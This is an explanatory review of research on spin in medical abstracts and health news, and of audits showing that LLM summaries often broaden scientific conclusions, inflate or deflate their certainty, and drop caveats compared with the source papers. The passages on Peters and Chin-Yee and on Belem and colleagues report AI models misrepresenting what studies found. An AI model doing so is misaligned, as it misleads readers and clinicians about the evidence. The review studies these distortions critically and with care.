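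This suggests that doctors can often discount an overstated conclusion when they can see the main result. But some of the overstatements were mild. One conclusion was that there was strong evidence the treatment did not relieve menopausal symptoms, and its only overstatement was the added claim that the treatment might slightly improve sleep and mood. The confidence interval also overlaps with the one from the cancer trial, so the two experiments' findings may differ less than their headline results suggest.

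Wording can also mislead some readers without changing the average much. *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts* (Tsujimoto, Aoki and colleagues, 2019) examined individual answers from the Japanese trial. Of the 286 physicians who read an overstated conclusion, 127 rated its validity at five or more out of ten. Physicians who had been in practice longer were more likely to do so. Among those who had led clinical research, 67 percent rated the overstated conclusion below five, compared with 49 percent of the rest. But half of the research leaders also rated accurate conclusions below five, compared with 40 percent of other physicians, so some of their apparent skill was a general tendency to give low ratings.

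Spin may affect readers most when a result is borderline. For *Influence of the statistical significance of results and spin on readers’ interpretation*, Jankowski, Boutron and Clarke (2022) wrote four abstracts about an invented trial of two back-pain drugs, Naranex and Bulofil. In all four, Naranex reduced disability by 1.31 points more than Bulofil on a 24-point scale. The difference was just statistically significant in two abstracts (p = 0.04) and just missed significance in the other two (p = 0.06), and one of each pair had spin. The 297 readers, 81 percent of them students, rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that Naranex was better.

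The median answer was 7 with or without spin when the result was significant, but when it was not, the median was 6 with spin and 1 without. That 5-point difference is large, but it comes from a single invented abstract, and about a quarter of randomised participants did not finish.

The answer of 1 is also questionable. The estimate favoured Naranex by exactly as much as in the significant version, with a little more uncertainty, so an answer near the middle would have been more sensible. The abstract without spin repeatedly stated that there was no statistically significant difference, and most readers evidently took this to mean that Naranex was no better. Accurate wording can therefore also leave readers too certain, in this case that a drug has no advantage.

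### Patients who read health news

Wording affected patients' judgements more than clinicians'. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news*, Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019) recruited 900 members of Inspire, an online community for patients and carers. They ran three trials, one each on news about laboratory and animal studies, early human trials without randomisation, and later randomised trials. Each trial used ten real news stories about drugs, with and without spin. Each participant read one story and rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, again from 0 to 10.

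The average was 7.5 with spin and 5.8 without for laboratory and animal research, 7.6 and 5.8 for early human trials, and 7.2 and 4.9 for randomised trials. These differences of 1.7, 1.8 and 2.3 points are all much larger than chance would explain. To explain why they are also larger than the difference among cancer researchers, Boutron and colleagues suggest that researchers have more practice at interpreting studies, that news stories contain more spin, and that abstracts at least report the design, sample size and estimated effect.

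These differences measure the combined effect of caveats and other edits. The team added cautions to all the stories, but it also rewrote the headlines, removed flattering language and unjustified extrapolations, and cut or changed some expert interviews. Some cautions were much stronger than an ordinary hedge. The standard one for animal and laboratory research was that fewer than 1 percent of drugs tested at that stage win approval for patients. The average rating among people who read the careful versions of those stories was still 5.8 out of 10.

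The effect would probably be smaller for typical news, because the team picked the story with the most spin when several covered the same study. They also invited 80,763 people to get 900 participants. Most participants were women over 50, and more than half relied on health news for health decisions. Random assignment makes the comparison fair within this group, but other readers might react less.

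### Adding a caveat without changing the claim

A summarizer could leave a strong claim unchanged and add a sentence about its limits. *Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews* (2014) tested this on 300 clinicians who had published trials. The researchers took 30 abstracts of reviews that favoured a treatment and added up to two sentences just before each conclusion on the weaknesses of the evidence, such as poor-quality studies or conflicting results. They did not edit the conclusions.

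Adding the limitations made no detectable difference to readers' confidence in the results, which averaged 4.4 out of 10 with them and 4.6 without. The confidence interval rules out a drop of more than about 0.7 points. Ratings of the treatment's benefit, the validity of the conclusions and the influence on clinical practice didn't differ significantly either. These readers were already sceptical, and many may have assumed the usual weaknesses without being told. People who don't know those weaknesses might gain more from the warning.

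Bott and colleagues (2019), whose work Adams and colleagues describe as parallel to their own trial, found that caveats in news stories led readers to rate the researchers as less confident but did not make the stories less interesting. However, readers can recognize that a researcher is cautious without becoming more cautious about the treatment themselves.

The experiments support correcting an overstated claim more than adding a disclaimer to it. The large effects came from trials that changed headlines, results or conclusions, while the trial that only added a limitations section and left the conclusion unchanged found no effect. This comparison is rough because the readers and texts differed, and none of these trials directly compared a corrected claim with an overstated claim plus a caveat.

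The position of a caveat could also matter. In *UK science press officers, professional vision and the generation of expectations*, interviewed press officers cared that a caveat was present but not necessarily where it appeared. Journalists have repeatedly pointed out that people are unlikely to read a whole article, so many readers will never reach a caveat in the last paragraph, even though it would satisfy the press officers.

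### How broadly people and models read a generic

Peters and colleagues tested how broadly different readers interpret generics, such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". They took 18 one-sentence conclusions from psychology and medicine and wrote three versions of each, one as a generic, one in the past tense, and one with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests"). Each participant saw all 18 conclusions, six in each version, and rated on five-point scales how broadly the conclusion applied, how credible it was, and how likely they were to engage with it, for instance by sharing it or reading more.

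The participants were 192 laypeople, who had at most an undergraduate degree, and 240 people with postgraduate or professional degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine. The team also collected 50 sets of answers from each of two chatbots, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. The table gives each group's ratings of generics relative to laypeople's, in points on the five-point scales.

| Group | How broadly it applies | Credibility | Likely engagement |
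|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.17 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 | −0.17 (not significant) |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 | +0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 | +0.42 |

A psychologist or biomedical researcher who writes a generic therefore probably means something narrower than a lay reader will take from it. Scientists from other fields and other highly educated participants didn't differ significantly from laypeople, which suggests that knowledge of the field, rather than education in general, makes people cautious. But those two groups had only about 20 people each, so the study could easily have missed a difference.

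Peters and colleagues had predicted that laypeople would give the highest ratings, but both models gave higher ones. The models consistently rated generics as broad and credible, which might help explain why models write so many of them. However, the ratings don't show what the models believe, if they believe anything, and 50 runs of one model are not comparable to 50 independent people. DeepSeek often justified its ratings by citing other research. In those cases, the wider evidence might justify a high rating even though the sentence itself provided no evidence.

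Across all groups, readers judged past-tense claims to be 0.36 points narrower than generics, and hedged claims 0.30 points narrower. But the past tense narrowed the claim less for laypeople than for specialists, and laypeople still thought the findings applied broadly. A summarizer therefore can't protect lay readers just by keeping the past tense. For these readers, the change from "was" to "is" that Peters and Chin-Yee count as a broadening may matter less than the loss of a qualifier that states who took part.

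These ratings may partly measure what people think a sentence asserts, rather than whether they believe the finding extends that far. Participants also saw each sentence without the surrounding article, so the results are more relevant to people reading a headline or one-line summary than to people reading several paragraphs.

### Do caveats bore or confuse readers?

There is only weak evidence that caveats make a text dull, which is the usual defence of dropping them. Bott and colleagues found that caveats caused no loss of interest. In the study of generics, hedging lowered people's likely engagement by only 0.07 points on a five-point scale, and the past tense lowered it by 0.05. Past-tense claims were slightly more credible than generics, and hedged claims were slightly less credible.

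One result from the cancer trial does support the defence: clinicians were more interested in reading the full article after an abstract with spin than after one without (5.1 against 4.3 out of 10). Exaggeration may attract some attention, even from readers who think the study is less rigorous. Journal editors might welcome the extra readers, but people who read only the abstract are left with a distorted impression.

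The worry about confusion is better founded, because some hedges carry very little information. When Peters and colleagues asked people how best to report a significant finding with a medium-sized effect, 64 percent of those who chose a wording preferred "the study suggests", and only 6 percent wanted the generic wording. Many disliked "might". One participant objected that it "doesn't need any study at all to say that". ChatGPT-5 chose the generic wording in 52 percent of its answers, often because it seemed confident and easy to use. DeepSeek usually agreed with the human participants.

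This complaint should apply less to scope qualifiers, because "through 26 weeks" gives readers definite information about a trial, whereas "might" only signals doubt. But none of these experiments isolated the effect of a dose, a time limit or a description of the patients, so they can't show how much harm it does to leave one out of a summary. They also didn't test comprehension directly, for example by asking readers which patients a result applied to.

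The experiments also covered a narrow range of readers, mostly clinicians, researchers, students or patients who follow health news. Even the laypeople in the study of generics were unusually well educated, since only 13 of all 432 participants had no degree. None of the experiments focused on executives, policymakers or regulators, who may have to approve something based on a short briefing. The experiments also measured opinions immediately after participants read one short text, when nothing depended on their answers.

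The closest evidence on real decisions comes from a study by Roest and colleagues, described in the review *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*. They compared journal articles on antidepressants for anxiety with reviews by the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency had judged the results questionable or negative in three trials that the journals reported with spin. But its reviewers assess drugs themselves, so their judgement doesn't show how officials would decide from the published summary alone.

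## Audits that compare AI summaries with the original papers

Researchers started checking LLM summaries of medical evidence soon after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. In 2023, Tang and colleagues found that models sometimes overstated results and sometimes made them ambiguous (as cited in Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026, *LLM or Human?*). In 2025, Peters and Chin-Yee measured how often summaries make broader claims than their sources. Journalists and other researchers still quote their figures, which are easy to misread.

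### What the coders counted

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 200 abstracts by taking the 25 most recent research abstracts from each of eight journals, working back from December 2023. Four were medical journals, *The Lancet*, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (*NEJM*), *JAMA* and the *BMJ*. The other four were *Nature*, *Science*, *Nature Human Behaviour* and *Psychological Science in the Public Interest*. They also collected 100 full articles on clinical studies from the medical journals. Ten models wrote 4,300 summaries of the abstracts, and three of them wrote 600 summaries of the articles.

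Two coders classified the conclusion of every original and every summary as "generalized" or "restricted". A conclusion was generalized if the text's results contained at least one generic, one present-tense claim or one recommendation, and restricted otherwise. A third coder, who didn't know where the texts came from, checked 100 of them and agreed well with the others (kappa between 0.79 and 0.95).

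The examples that Peters and Chin-Yee print differ a lot in seriousness.

- **Quantified to generic.** Among patients who had a hip or knee replaced for osteoarthritis, aspirin led to more blood clots within 90 days than enoxaparin, another drug against clotting. LLaMA 3.3 wrote that "enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots after these operations, and left out the 90 days and the osteoarthritis.
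- **Past to present tense.** Drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote, "The results suggest" that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. The summary gained a hedge and still counted as broader.
- **Description to recommendation.** A team concluded that an operation for patients at risk of losing a leg "was safe and could be performed successfully". DeepSeek called it "a safe and effective treatment option". Surgeons can perform an operation successfully without its helping the patient, so this change could matter to a doctor, while the one about coffee probably would not.

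The coffee summary and the leg summary each add one to the count.

### The two scores

Peters and Chin-Yee calculated two scores. The overall score is the number of summaries with a generalized conclusion minus the number of originals with one. The specific score is the number of originals with a restricted conclusion whose summaries had a generalized one.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a generalized conclusion and 80 a restricted one. ChatGPT-4o's summaries generalized 48 of the 80 restricted conclusions (60 percent), so its specific score is 48. The summaries also narrowed three of the 20 generalized conclusions, which left 65 summaries with a generalized conclusion. The overall score is therefore 65 − 20 = 45, three lower than the specific score because it subtracts the three narrowed conclusions.

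Broadened and narrowed conclusions can cancel out in the overall score. Across all 200 abstracts, Claude 2 broadened 10 conclusions and narrowed 13, so its overall score is close to zero even though it changed the scope of 23 texts.

Both scores depend heavily on verb tense. Peters and Chin-Yee count each kind of change separately for the four older models. GPT-4 Turbo, for instance, turned 51 of 200 texts from non-generic to generic, 41 from past to present tense, and 5 from description to recommendation. Its specific score was also 41. For each of these models, under every prompt, the specific score equals the number of changes from past to present. This is because generics and recommendations like "should be considered" are in the present tense by definition, so a text without a present-tense conclusion can't contain either. A high score therefore shows that a model often changed results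 to the present tense, but not how much else it changed.

### Differences between models

The table shows the results for the 100 medical abstracts when the team asked only for a summary. The team used some models through a chat website and others through an application programming interface (API). An API lets a program send text to a model and set its temperature, which controls how random the word choice is.

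| Model | Access | Summaries with a generalized conclusion (originals: 20) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Older models* | | | |
| Claude 2 | API | 19 | −1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | API | 34 | 14 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | API | 50 | 30 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | API | 51 | 31 |
| *Newer models* | | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Chat | 31 | 11 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Chat | 40 | 20 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | Chat | 41 | 21 |
| DeepSeek | Chat | 46 | 26 |
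| ChatGPT-4o | Chat | 65 | 45 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | API | 89 | 69 |

Overgeneralization varied widely between models. LLaMA 3.3 broadened 71 of the 80 restricted abstracts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened 14, so an average across chatbots would describe neither model.

Peters and Chin-Yee write that LLaMA 3.3's summaries were 39 times more likely than the originals to contain a generalized conclusion. That figure is an odds ratio. The probability was about four and a half times as high, at 89 percent for the summaries and 20 percent for the originals.

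The researchers classify summaries from six of the ten models as significantly broader than the abstracts, and those from the Claude models as not significantly different. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced only one fewer generalized summary than ChatGPT-4.5, which is among the six. Their p-values were 0.064 and 0.047, and neither meets the stricter threshold of 0.025 that the researchers had set to account for running several analyses. Claude 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed closer to the abstracts.

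Whether an abstract came from a medical journal mattered as much as which model summarized it. Of the 200 original abstracts, 108 had a generalized conclusion. Only 20 of those were medical, so the other 88 were among the 100 abstracts from other journals. By the same subtraction, the number of generalized summaries of those 100 abstracts was 88 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 91 for GPT-4 Turbo, 83 for LLaMA 2 and 86 for Claude 2. Almost all of the older models' increase in generalized conclusions over the originals therefore came from the medical abstracts.

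Peters and Chin-Yee mention that leading medical journals commonly prefer the past tense for results, so part of what they measured may be models departing from a house style. But the scores would also miss a lot of broadening in the other abstracts. Only 12 of those originally had a restricted conclusion, and if a text already contains one present-tense claim, its summary can't be counted as broader, however much wider it is.

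### The comparison with expert summaries

For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared the LLM summaries with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, which publishes short summaries of new clinical studies written by specialists for other doctors. The expert summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalized. The LLM summaries generalized more often than the expert summaries, with an odds ratio of 4.85 (95 percent confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

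The 4.85 figure is again an odds ratio, so the ratio of probabilities must be smaller. For example, if 30 percent of the experts' summaries had generalized, about 68 percent of the LLM summaries would have done so, a little more than twice the experts' rate.

The odds ratio of 4.85 also averages very different results. Measured against *Journal Watch*, the ratio was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo through the API, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. Four of the six sets of summaries came from GPT-4 Turbo, three of those four from repeated tests through the ChatGPT website, and none came from Claude or LLaMA. DeepSeek's summaries were less broad than GPT-4 Turbo's on medical abstracts but the broadest of the three models' on full articles, so a model's rank on one kind of text may not hold for another.

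The comparison supports the claim that these models generalized more than specialists who write for doctors, but not that they generalize more than people in general. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that university press offices have stronger reasons to overstate, and the British press-release studies found exaggerated causal claims in about a third of releases from 2011. Nobody has scored press releases and LLM summaries of the same papers with one set of rules.

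Peters and Chin-Yee also say their result challenges an earlier study in which physicians often preferred LLM summaries of clinical texts. *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research* (Spitale and Germani, 2026) reports that ten physicians in that study judged the best models' summaries equivalent to those by medical experts in 45 percent of cases and better in 36 percent. The results are compatible because the physicians judged completeness and correctness, and a summary can meet both criteria while stating its conclusion too broadly.

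### Are newer models worse?

Peters and Chin-Yee report that newer models tended to overgeneralize more. On the medical abstracts, the overall score averages 18.5 for the four older models and 32 for the six newer ones. ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 account for most of that gap, and the medians are close (22 and 23.5). DeepSeek, one of three models singled out in the paper's abstract, scored lower than the older GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA 2 when given a plain request for a summary.

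The two LLaMA models give the cleanest comparison because the team ran both through the API with the same prompt, temperature and abstracts. The score rose from 31 to 69. Claude's score also rose, from −1 to 11 to 20. The GPT models' scores rose from 14 to 30 to 45, then fell to 21 with ChatGPT-4.5, the most recent model in the study.

The Claude and GPT comparisons are less certain because the older scores came from the API and the newer ones from chat websites. The websites don't let users choose the temperature, and their operators can add instructions that users never see. Peters and Chin-Yee found no significant difference between chat websites and the API at a temperature of 0.7, but they tested only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both ways. Settings can matter, since summaries generated at a temperature of 0 had fewer generalized conclusions, while asking for accuracy went with more of them in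 most models. The team also tested the newer models only on medical texts, where a change of tense affects the score most.

LLaMA 3.3's summaries clearly contained broader claims than its predecessor's, and the same may be true of the later Claude models. This isn't enough to establish a general trend, and developers have since replaced all ten models.

### Evidence on later models

No published audit appears to have repeated this coding on the models of 2026. The closest to a retest is an informal test that Grawitch describes in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, a post on his Substack newsletter. He gave Peters and Chin-Yee's article to ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the three prompts from their study, and the same kinds of generalization "did not reliably appear". He calls the test anecdotal, and because it used only one article, it shows little more than that the problem may depend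 on the model version.

Recent GPT models can also err in the opposite direction, by understating claims. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT and asked for a revision that would hold up under peer review. Another LLM then classified how each original claim had changed. GPT-4o weakened 15 percent of the claims or limited them to the tested settings, compared with 38 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 12 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Astra also retracted 7.9 percent of the claims, meaning that it wrote that they did not hold or had not been shown, compared with 0.2 percent for GPT-4o and 0.4 percent for Claude Opus 5.5.

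The number of unsupported qualifications the models added depended heavily on the request. When Liao and colleagues asked the models only to polish a paragraph, they added none. When asked for a scientifically accurate paragraph, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 added as many as they did for a peer reviewer. In the 2025 audit, by contrast, a request to avoid inaccuracies made most models' conclusions broader. The two studies don't contradict each other, because revising a paragraph is a different task from summarizing a paper, but they make it harder to describe newer models as bolder in general.

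Most other recent studies ask readers or algorithms to rate a summary's quality, which is a poor guide to how broad its claims are. In *Confidence without consensus?* (Hack, Resnik and colleagues, 2026), eight urologists read the published abstracts of 15 studies and new abstracts of the same studies by Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, without knowing which was which. They recognized the AI abstracts 49 percent of the time, and their credibility ratings did not differ between sources. If any of the AI abstracts were too broad, this evidently did not lower their ratings. Hack and colleagues published all 60 abstracts, so other researchers could still code them for scope as a small audit of 2026 models.

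Expert ratings can also be very noisy. In *Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry*, experts gave summaries by GPT-5 Deep Research an average quality rating of 8.06 and human summaries 7.97, but the experts barely agreed with each other (an intraclass correlation of 0.06).

 

Automatic benchmarks may reward summaries that leave out caveats. *Not too long do read* (2025) found that larger models don't necessarily beat smaller ones at very short scientific summaries, but it scored them partly on their similarity to expert summaries, which may themselves leave out limits. *A systematic evaluation and benchmarking of text summarization methods for biomedical literature* used a prompt that told models to preserve "essential context and nuance" and avoid "unnecessary qualifiers", without specifying which qualifiers were unnecessary. *Systematic assessment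 of text summarization methods for biomedical literature* points out that GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature, so the 2025 audit can no longer be repeated exactly on every model.

### Broader need not mean wrong

Grawitch accepts that the models broadened the wording but disputes that this was a mistake. Peters and Chin-Yee judged summaries against abstracts, which he considers the most cautious and compressed part of a paper. Researchers routinely generalize further in the discussion section, and readers expect a summary to do some of that interpreting. He argues that the study measures fidelity to a text and cannot distinguish exaggeration from reasonable inference.

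He is right about what the scores measure, and Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that generics can make science more accessible. A specific score of 48 is not an error rate of 48 percent, because some of the 48 broader conclusions may be true and some of the changes are slight. But Peters and colleagues found that laypeople read generics more broadly than most scientists do, so a change that looks slight to a specialist may still mislead other readers.

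Grawitch's account of abstracts is weaker. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had an LLM rate how strongly papers stated their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. An LLM's ratings are uncertain evidence, but they are consistent with the work of Boutron's team, who found that spin was more common in the conclusions of abstracts than in discussions. Grawitch may be closer to the truth for the social sciences, his main example.

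The objection also doesn't apply to the full articles, because the source text included their discussion sections. LLM summaries still generalized more often than the articles did (odds ratio 6.72).

Spitale and Germani offer a way to decide when broadening a finding matters. They describe the value of a summary of length L as V(L) = R(L) × U(L) / C(L), where R is how much of the source a reader can reconstruct, U is whether the reader can act on the summary, and C is the attention needed to read it. Shortening a summary at first reduces C faster than R, so its value rises. But once the summary drops the conditions under which the finding holds, U collapses, and so does the value. This happens at a shorter length for someone deciding whether to open a paper than for someone writing a clinical guideline.

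The formula is an illustration, and they have not measured any of its terms, but it explains why Grawitch's defence works for some uses and not others. They also worry that a summary made for screening papers could end up in a guideline or grant application, where readers wouldn't know its original purpose, though they say nobody has tracked whether this happens.

Even an overstated summary may help the many casual readers who would otherwise read nothing. This argument is less persuasive for anyone who would have read the abstract, which is already short and, in the medical journals, was usually more carefully worded than the summary.

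The audit did not measure how many of the broader claims were wrong. To find out, specialists would have to judge each one against the wider evidence, as Haber's reviewers did for health news. Until then, the scores show how often readers would mistake a model's inference for the researchers' own conclusion.

### How the audit itself was summarized

Peters's university, Utrecht, reported in a news item, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, that LLMs "produce inaccurate conclusions" in "up to 73 per cent" of cases. Peters and Chin-Yee had counted conclusions that were broader than the source, which can still be accurate. The 73 percent comes from LLaMA 3.3, on medical abstracts, with a prompt that told it not to introduce inaccuracies. With the same prompt, the figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 8 percent. "Up to" makes the 73 percent defensible, but most readers would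 not guess how far below it the other models fell.

Utrecht University also reports that chatbots exaggerated more when asked for accuracy, but omits the exception for Claude. It says they were "nearly five times as likely" as humans to generalize broadly, which treats an odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities. The item does keep some limits by stating that six of the ten models exaggerated, quoting Peters saying that the differences were often subtle, and recommending Claude as the most faithful.

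Some of the overstatement in the publicity came from the paper's own abstract. The abstract describes generalizations "broader than warranted by the original study", although the authors did not test whether they were warranted, and it gives the odds ratio as "nearly five times more likely". Yavchitz and colleagues found the same pattern in publicity for clinical trials.

The claim about newer models also became stronger. The paper says that they "tended to perform worse", but exempts ChatGPT-4.5. The headline of Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* adds that "the newest models are especially guilty". ChatGPT-4.5, the newest model in the study, scored lower than GPT-4 Turbo.

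## Controlled experiments on rewriting and expressed certainty

Peters and Chin-Yee scored the scope of a claim, largely through its verb tense, so their audit would miss a summary that changed "may be" to "is". Summaries also have to leave things out, so it is hard to tell whether a hedge disappeared only for lack of space. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, avoided both problems by asking models to reword single sentences and measuring whether each new sentence sounded more or less certain than the original. Rewording a sentence doesn't require dropping anything, so the models could in principle have preserved the certainty of every sentence.

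### Measuring a change in certainty

Let c(x) be the certainty that a text x expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a source text and its rewrite, the certainty difference is

δ = c(rewrite) − c(source).

A positive δ means the rewrite inflated the source's certainty, and a negative δ means it deflated it. The distortion rate is the share of pairs in which δ is not zero, which is the sum of the upward and downward rates. If 30 of 100 rewrites are firmer than their sources and 15 are weaker, the distortion rate is 45 percent and the ratio of inflation to deflation is 2. Slight and drastic changes count equally toward the distortion rate.

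Nobody can read c directly from a sentence. Earlier researchers trained small classifiers to score one text at a time, but these give high scores to almost everything. One gave 0.997 to a sentence in which findings "suggested" something and 0.999 to a version in which they "strongly support" it.

Belem and colleagues therefore estimated the difference itself by having another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, compare the two texts. They labelled the texts Text A and Text B, without indicating which was the source. The model chose one of five answers, from "Clearly A" through "No Clear Difference" to "Clearly B". The team ran each comparison twice, with the order swapped the second time. They kept the weaker answer if both answers favoured the same text, and counted a tie if the answers favoured different texts.

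To see whether the judge could detect changes, they tested an early version on sentences that other models had edited to sound less certain, more certain or equally certain, with 100 pairs of each kind. It detected the change in 99 of the weakened sentences and 91 of the strengthened ones. But it also reported a change in 13 of the pairs that were meant to be equal, rating nine as more certain and four as less certain. Some of those pairs may really have differed a little, but the distortion rates probably still include some sentences whose certainty did not change.

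They also compared the final judge with people. After excluding nine for poor attention, they had 129 American annotators with university degrees, who each compared 20 pairs from a set of 240. The annotators often disagreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The judge's answers correlated at 0.47 with the annotators' average rating, which is a steadier standard than individual ratings. A typical annotator's answers correlated at 0.34 with the average of the others. The judge therefore predicts the group's view better than one person does, although this is not hard when people disagree this much.

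A correlation shows that the judge ranks pairs in roughly the order people would, but its threshold between "no clear difference" and a slight one may differ from theirs, and every distortion rate depends on that threshold. The annotators rated only findings from science papers, so the results on medical text weren't checked against human ratings in the same way. One radiology report said that fluid around the heart "would be difficult to exclude", and a model reworded this to say that it was difficult to determine whether there was any. The judge rated the rewrite as clearly more certain, though both sentences express the same doubt.

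### Distortion by task and model

For the science material, models had to paraphrase 397 one-sentence findings from research papers or rewrite them as a *New York Times* journalist would. For the medical material, they had to paraphrase 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports or simplify them for patients. Half of these sentences were chosen because they expressed uncertainty. The table shows the ratio of inflation to deflation, averaged over the two tasks in each field.

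| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | Ratio | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, simplified | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 0.9 | 25.8% | 12.5% | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 1.5 | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 1.7 | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 2.0 | 31.1% | 18.2% | 1.9 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 1.0 | 38.3% | 26.0% | 0.6 |

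Most of the ratios lie between 1.5 and 2, but GPT-5.4 nano and LLaMA were about as likely to weaken a science finding as to strengthen it. On radiology text, LLaMA weakened claims more often than it strengthened them.

One finding in the set reads "These studies provide evidence that treatment of growth factors can be used" to make amputation wounds regenerate. GPT-5.4 nano's news version is nearly the same. Claude Haiku 4.5 opened with "Scientists have discovered" and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with "Researchers have discovered", which present the result as settled. Qwen3 did the same and added that the work offered "new hope for advanced healing therapies".

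The instructions may explain part of the gap between the two fields. The prompt for paraphrasing science, unlike the one for radiology, included an instruction to avoid copying phrases from the source. This could lead models to replace a word like "suggests" even where the best paraphrase would keep it. Another explanation, suggested by Belem and colleagues, is that models may have encountered similar scientific claims in training and reuse familiar phrasing, whereas they have no prior information about a particular patient's lungs.

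The paper's abstract reports distortion in "up to 75%" of outputs. That figure comes from the news task, where most of the changes were slight. When the team counted only the pairs in which the judge saw a clear difference, the rates for news rewriting fell to between 4.3 and 15.6 percent. Four of the five models still made more clear changes upward than downward, by ratios of 1.4 to 1.8.

Rates also fell when the team replaced the judge with the best of the older classifiers, to 25–36 percent for science paraphrases and 29–42 percent for news. By that measure, LLaMA also inflated findings more often than it deflated them, almost twice as often in science paraphrases and about ten times as often in radiology paraphrases (11.8 percent against 1.2 percent). The classifier matches human annotations less closely than GPT-5.4 mini does, so its results shouldn't replace the judge's, but LLaMA's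 apparent balance is clearly not a firm result. GPT-5.4 nano stayed close to balanced on science under both measures.

An imbalance could arise if most of the sources were tentative, because a tentative sentence leaves more room for strengthening. To check this, the team had the judge compare the source sentences with each other, ranked them by certainty, and compared the top and bottom quarters. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano strengthened 50 to 75 percent of the least certain science findings, and models weakened 20 to 50 percent of the most certain ones. Since the two groups are the same size, an excess of tentative sources doesn't explain the difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also strengthened about 20 percent of the most certain findings. Gemini, for example, paraphrased "sound evidence" of a relationship as a demonstration of "a clear link".

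### Larger models

The first five models are mostly small and cheap, so the team also tested larger ones from the same developers. To limit costs, they ran the larger models on only the two tasks with the most distortion, news rewriting for science and paraphrasing for radiology. The table shows the downward rate after the slash, which is the total rate minus the upward rate.

| Model | Science news: distortion | Up / down | Radiology paraphrase: distortion | Up / down |
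|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 44.3% | 23.2 / 21.1 | 25.8% | 20.8 / 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 39.5% | 15.1 / 24.4 | 11.1% | 9.8 / 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1 / 31.0 | 19.0% | 16.2 / 2.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 49.6 / 25.2 | 29.1% | 19.9 / 9.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.8% | 40.1 / 26.7 | 27.0% | 11.4 / 15.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7 / 24.0 | 27.4% | 17.4 / 10.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75.3% | 48.6 / 26.7 | 24.3% | 14.8 / 9.5 |
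| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9 / 19.6 | 18.6% | 15.5 / 3.1 |

Opus 4.7 inflated about a third fewer findings on the news task than the smaller Haiku 4.5. Gemini 3.5 Flash distorted slightly fewer findings than its smaller relative, but a larger share of its changes made the finding stronger. GPT-5.4 distorted as many findings as GPT-5.4 nano, and two-thirds of its changes made the finding weaker. The paper's general conclusion that models tend to inflate findings therefore doesn't hold for the larger GPT models on news, though it does on radiology. Liao and colleagues, a separate team, also found recent GPT models understating scientific claims by adding unsupported qualifications to computer science papers.

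GPT-5.4 mini is both one of the models tested and the judge, and a model may rate its own style more favourably. The older classifier, which is not a GPT model, ranked the GPT models in the same order, so this bias is unlikely to explain mini's low rates.

### Whole abstracts and reports

Because people usually ask for a summary of a text rather than a rewrite of one sentence, the team had the five original models paraphrase 500 research abstracts and summarize each in a single sentence. They chose abstracts from 2020, before chatbots were widely used, to be almost certain that people had written them. The models also paraphrased and simplified the findings sections of 800 chest X-ray reports.

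A rewrite of a whole text can merge or drop claims, so the judge first matched each claim with its counterpart and then compared the two. The models changed the certainty of 15 to 25 percent of the matched claims from abstracts. They raised certainty 3.1 to 11.3 times as often as they lowered it, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest ratio. For X-ray reports, the models changed the certainty of only 2 to 5 percent of sentences, with ratios from 0.9 to 4.6.

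These percentages look lower than the ones for single sentences partly because they are calculated per claim, and an abstract contains several claims. They also exclude any claim that the rewrite dropped, so a summary that keeps the main result but omits the sentence about its limits is not counted as an error.

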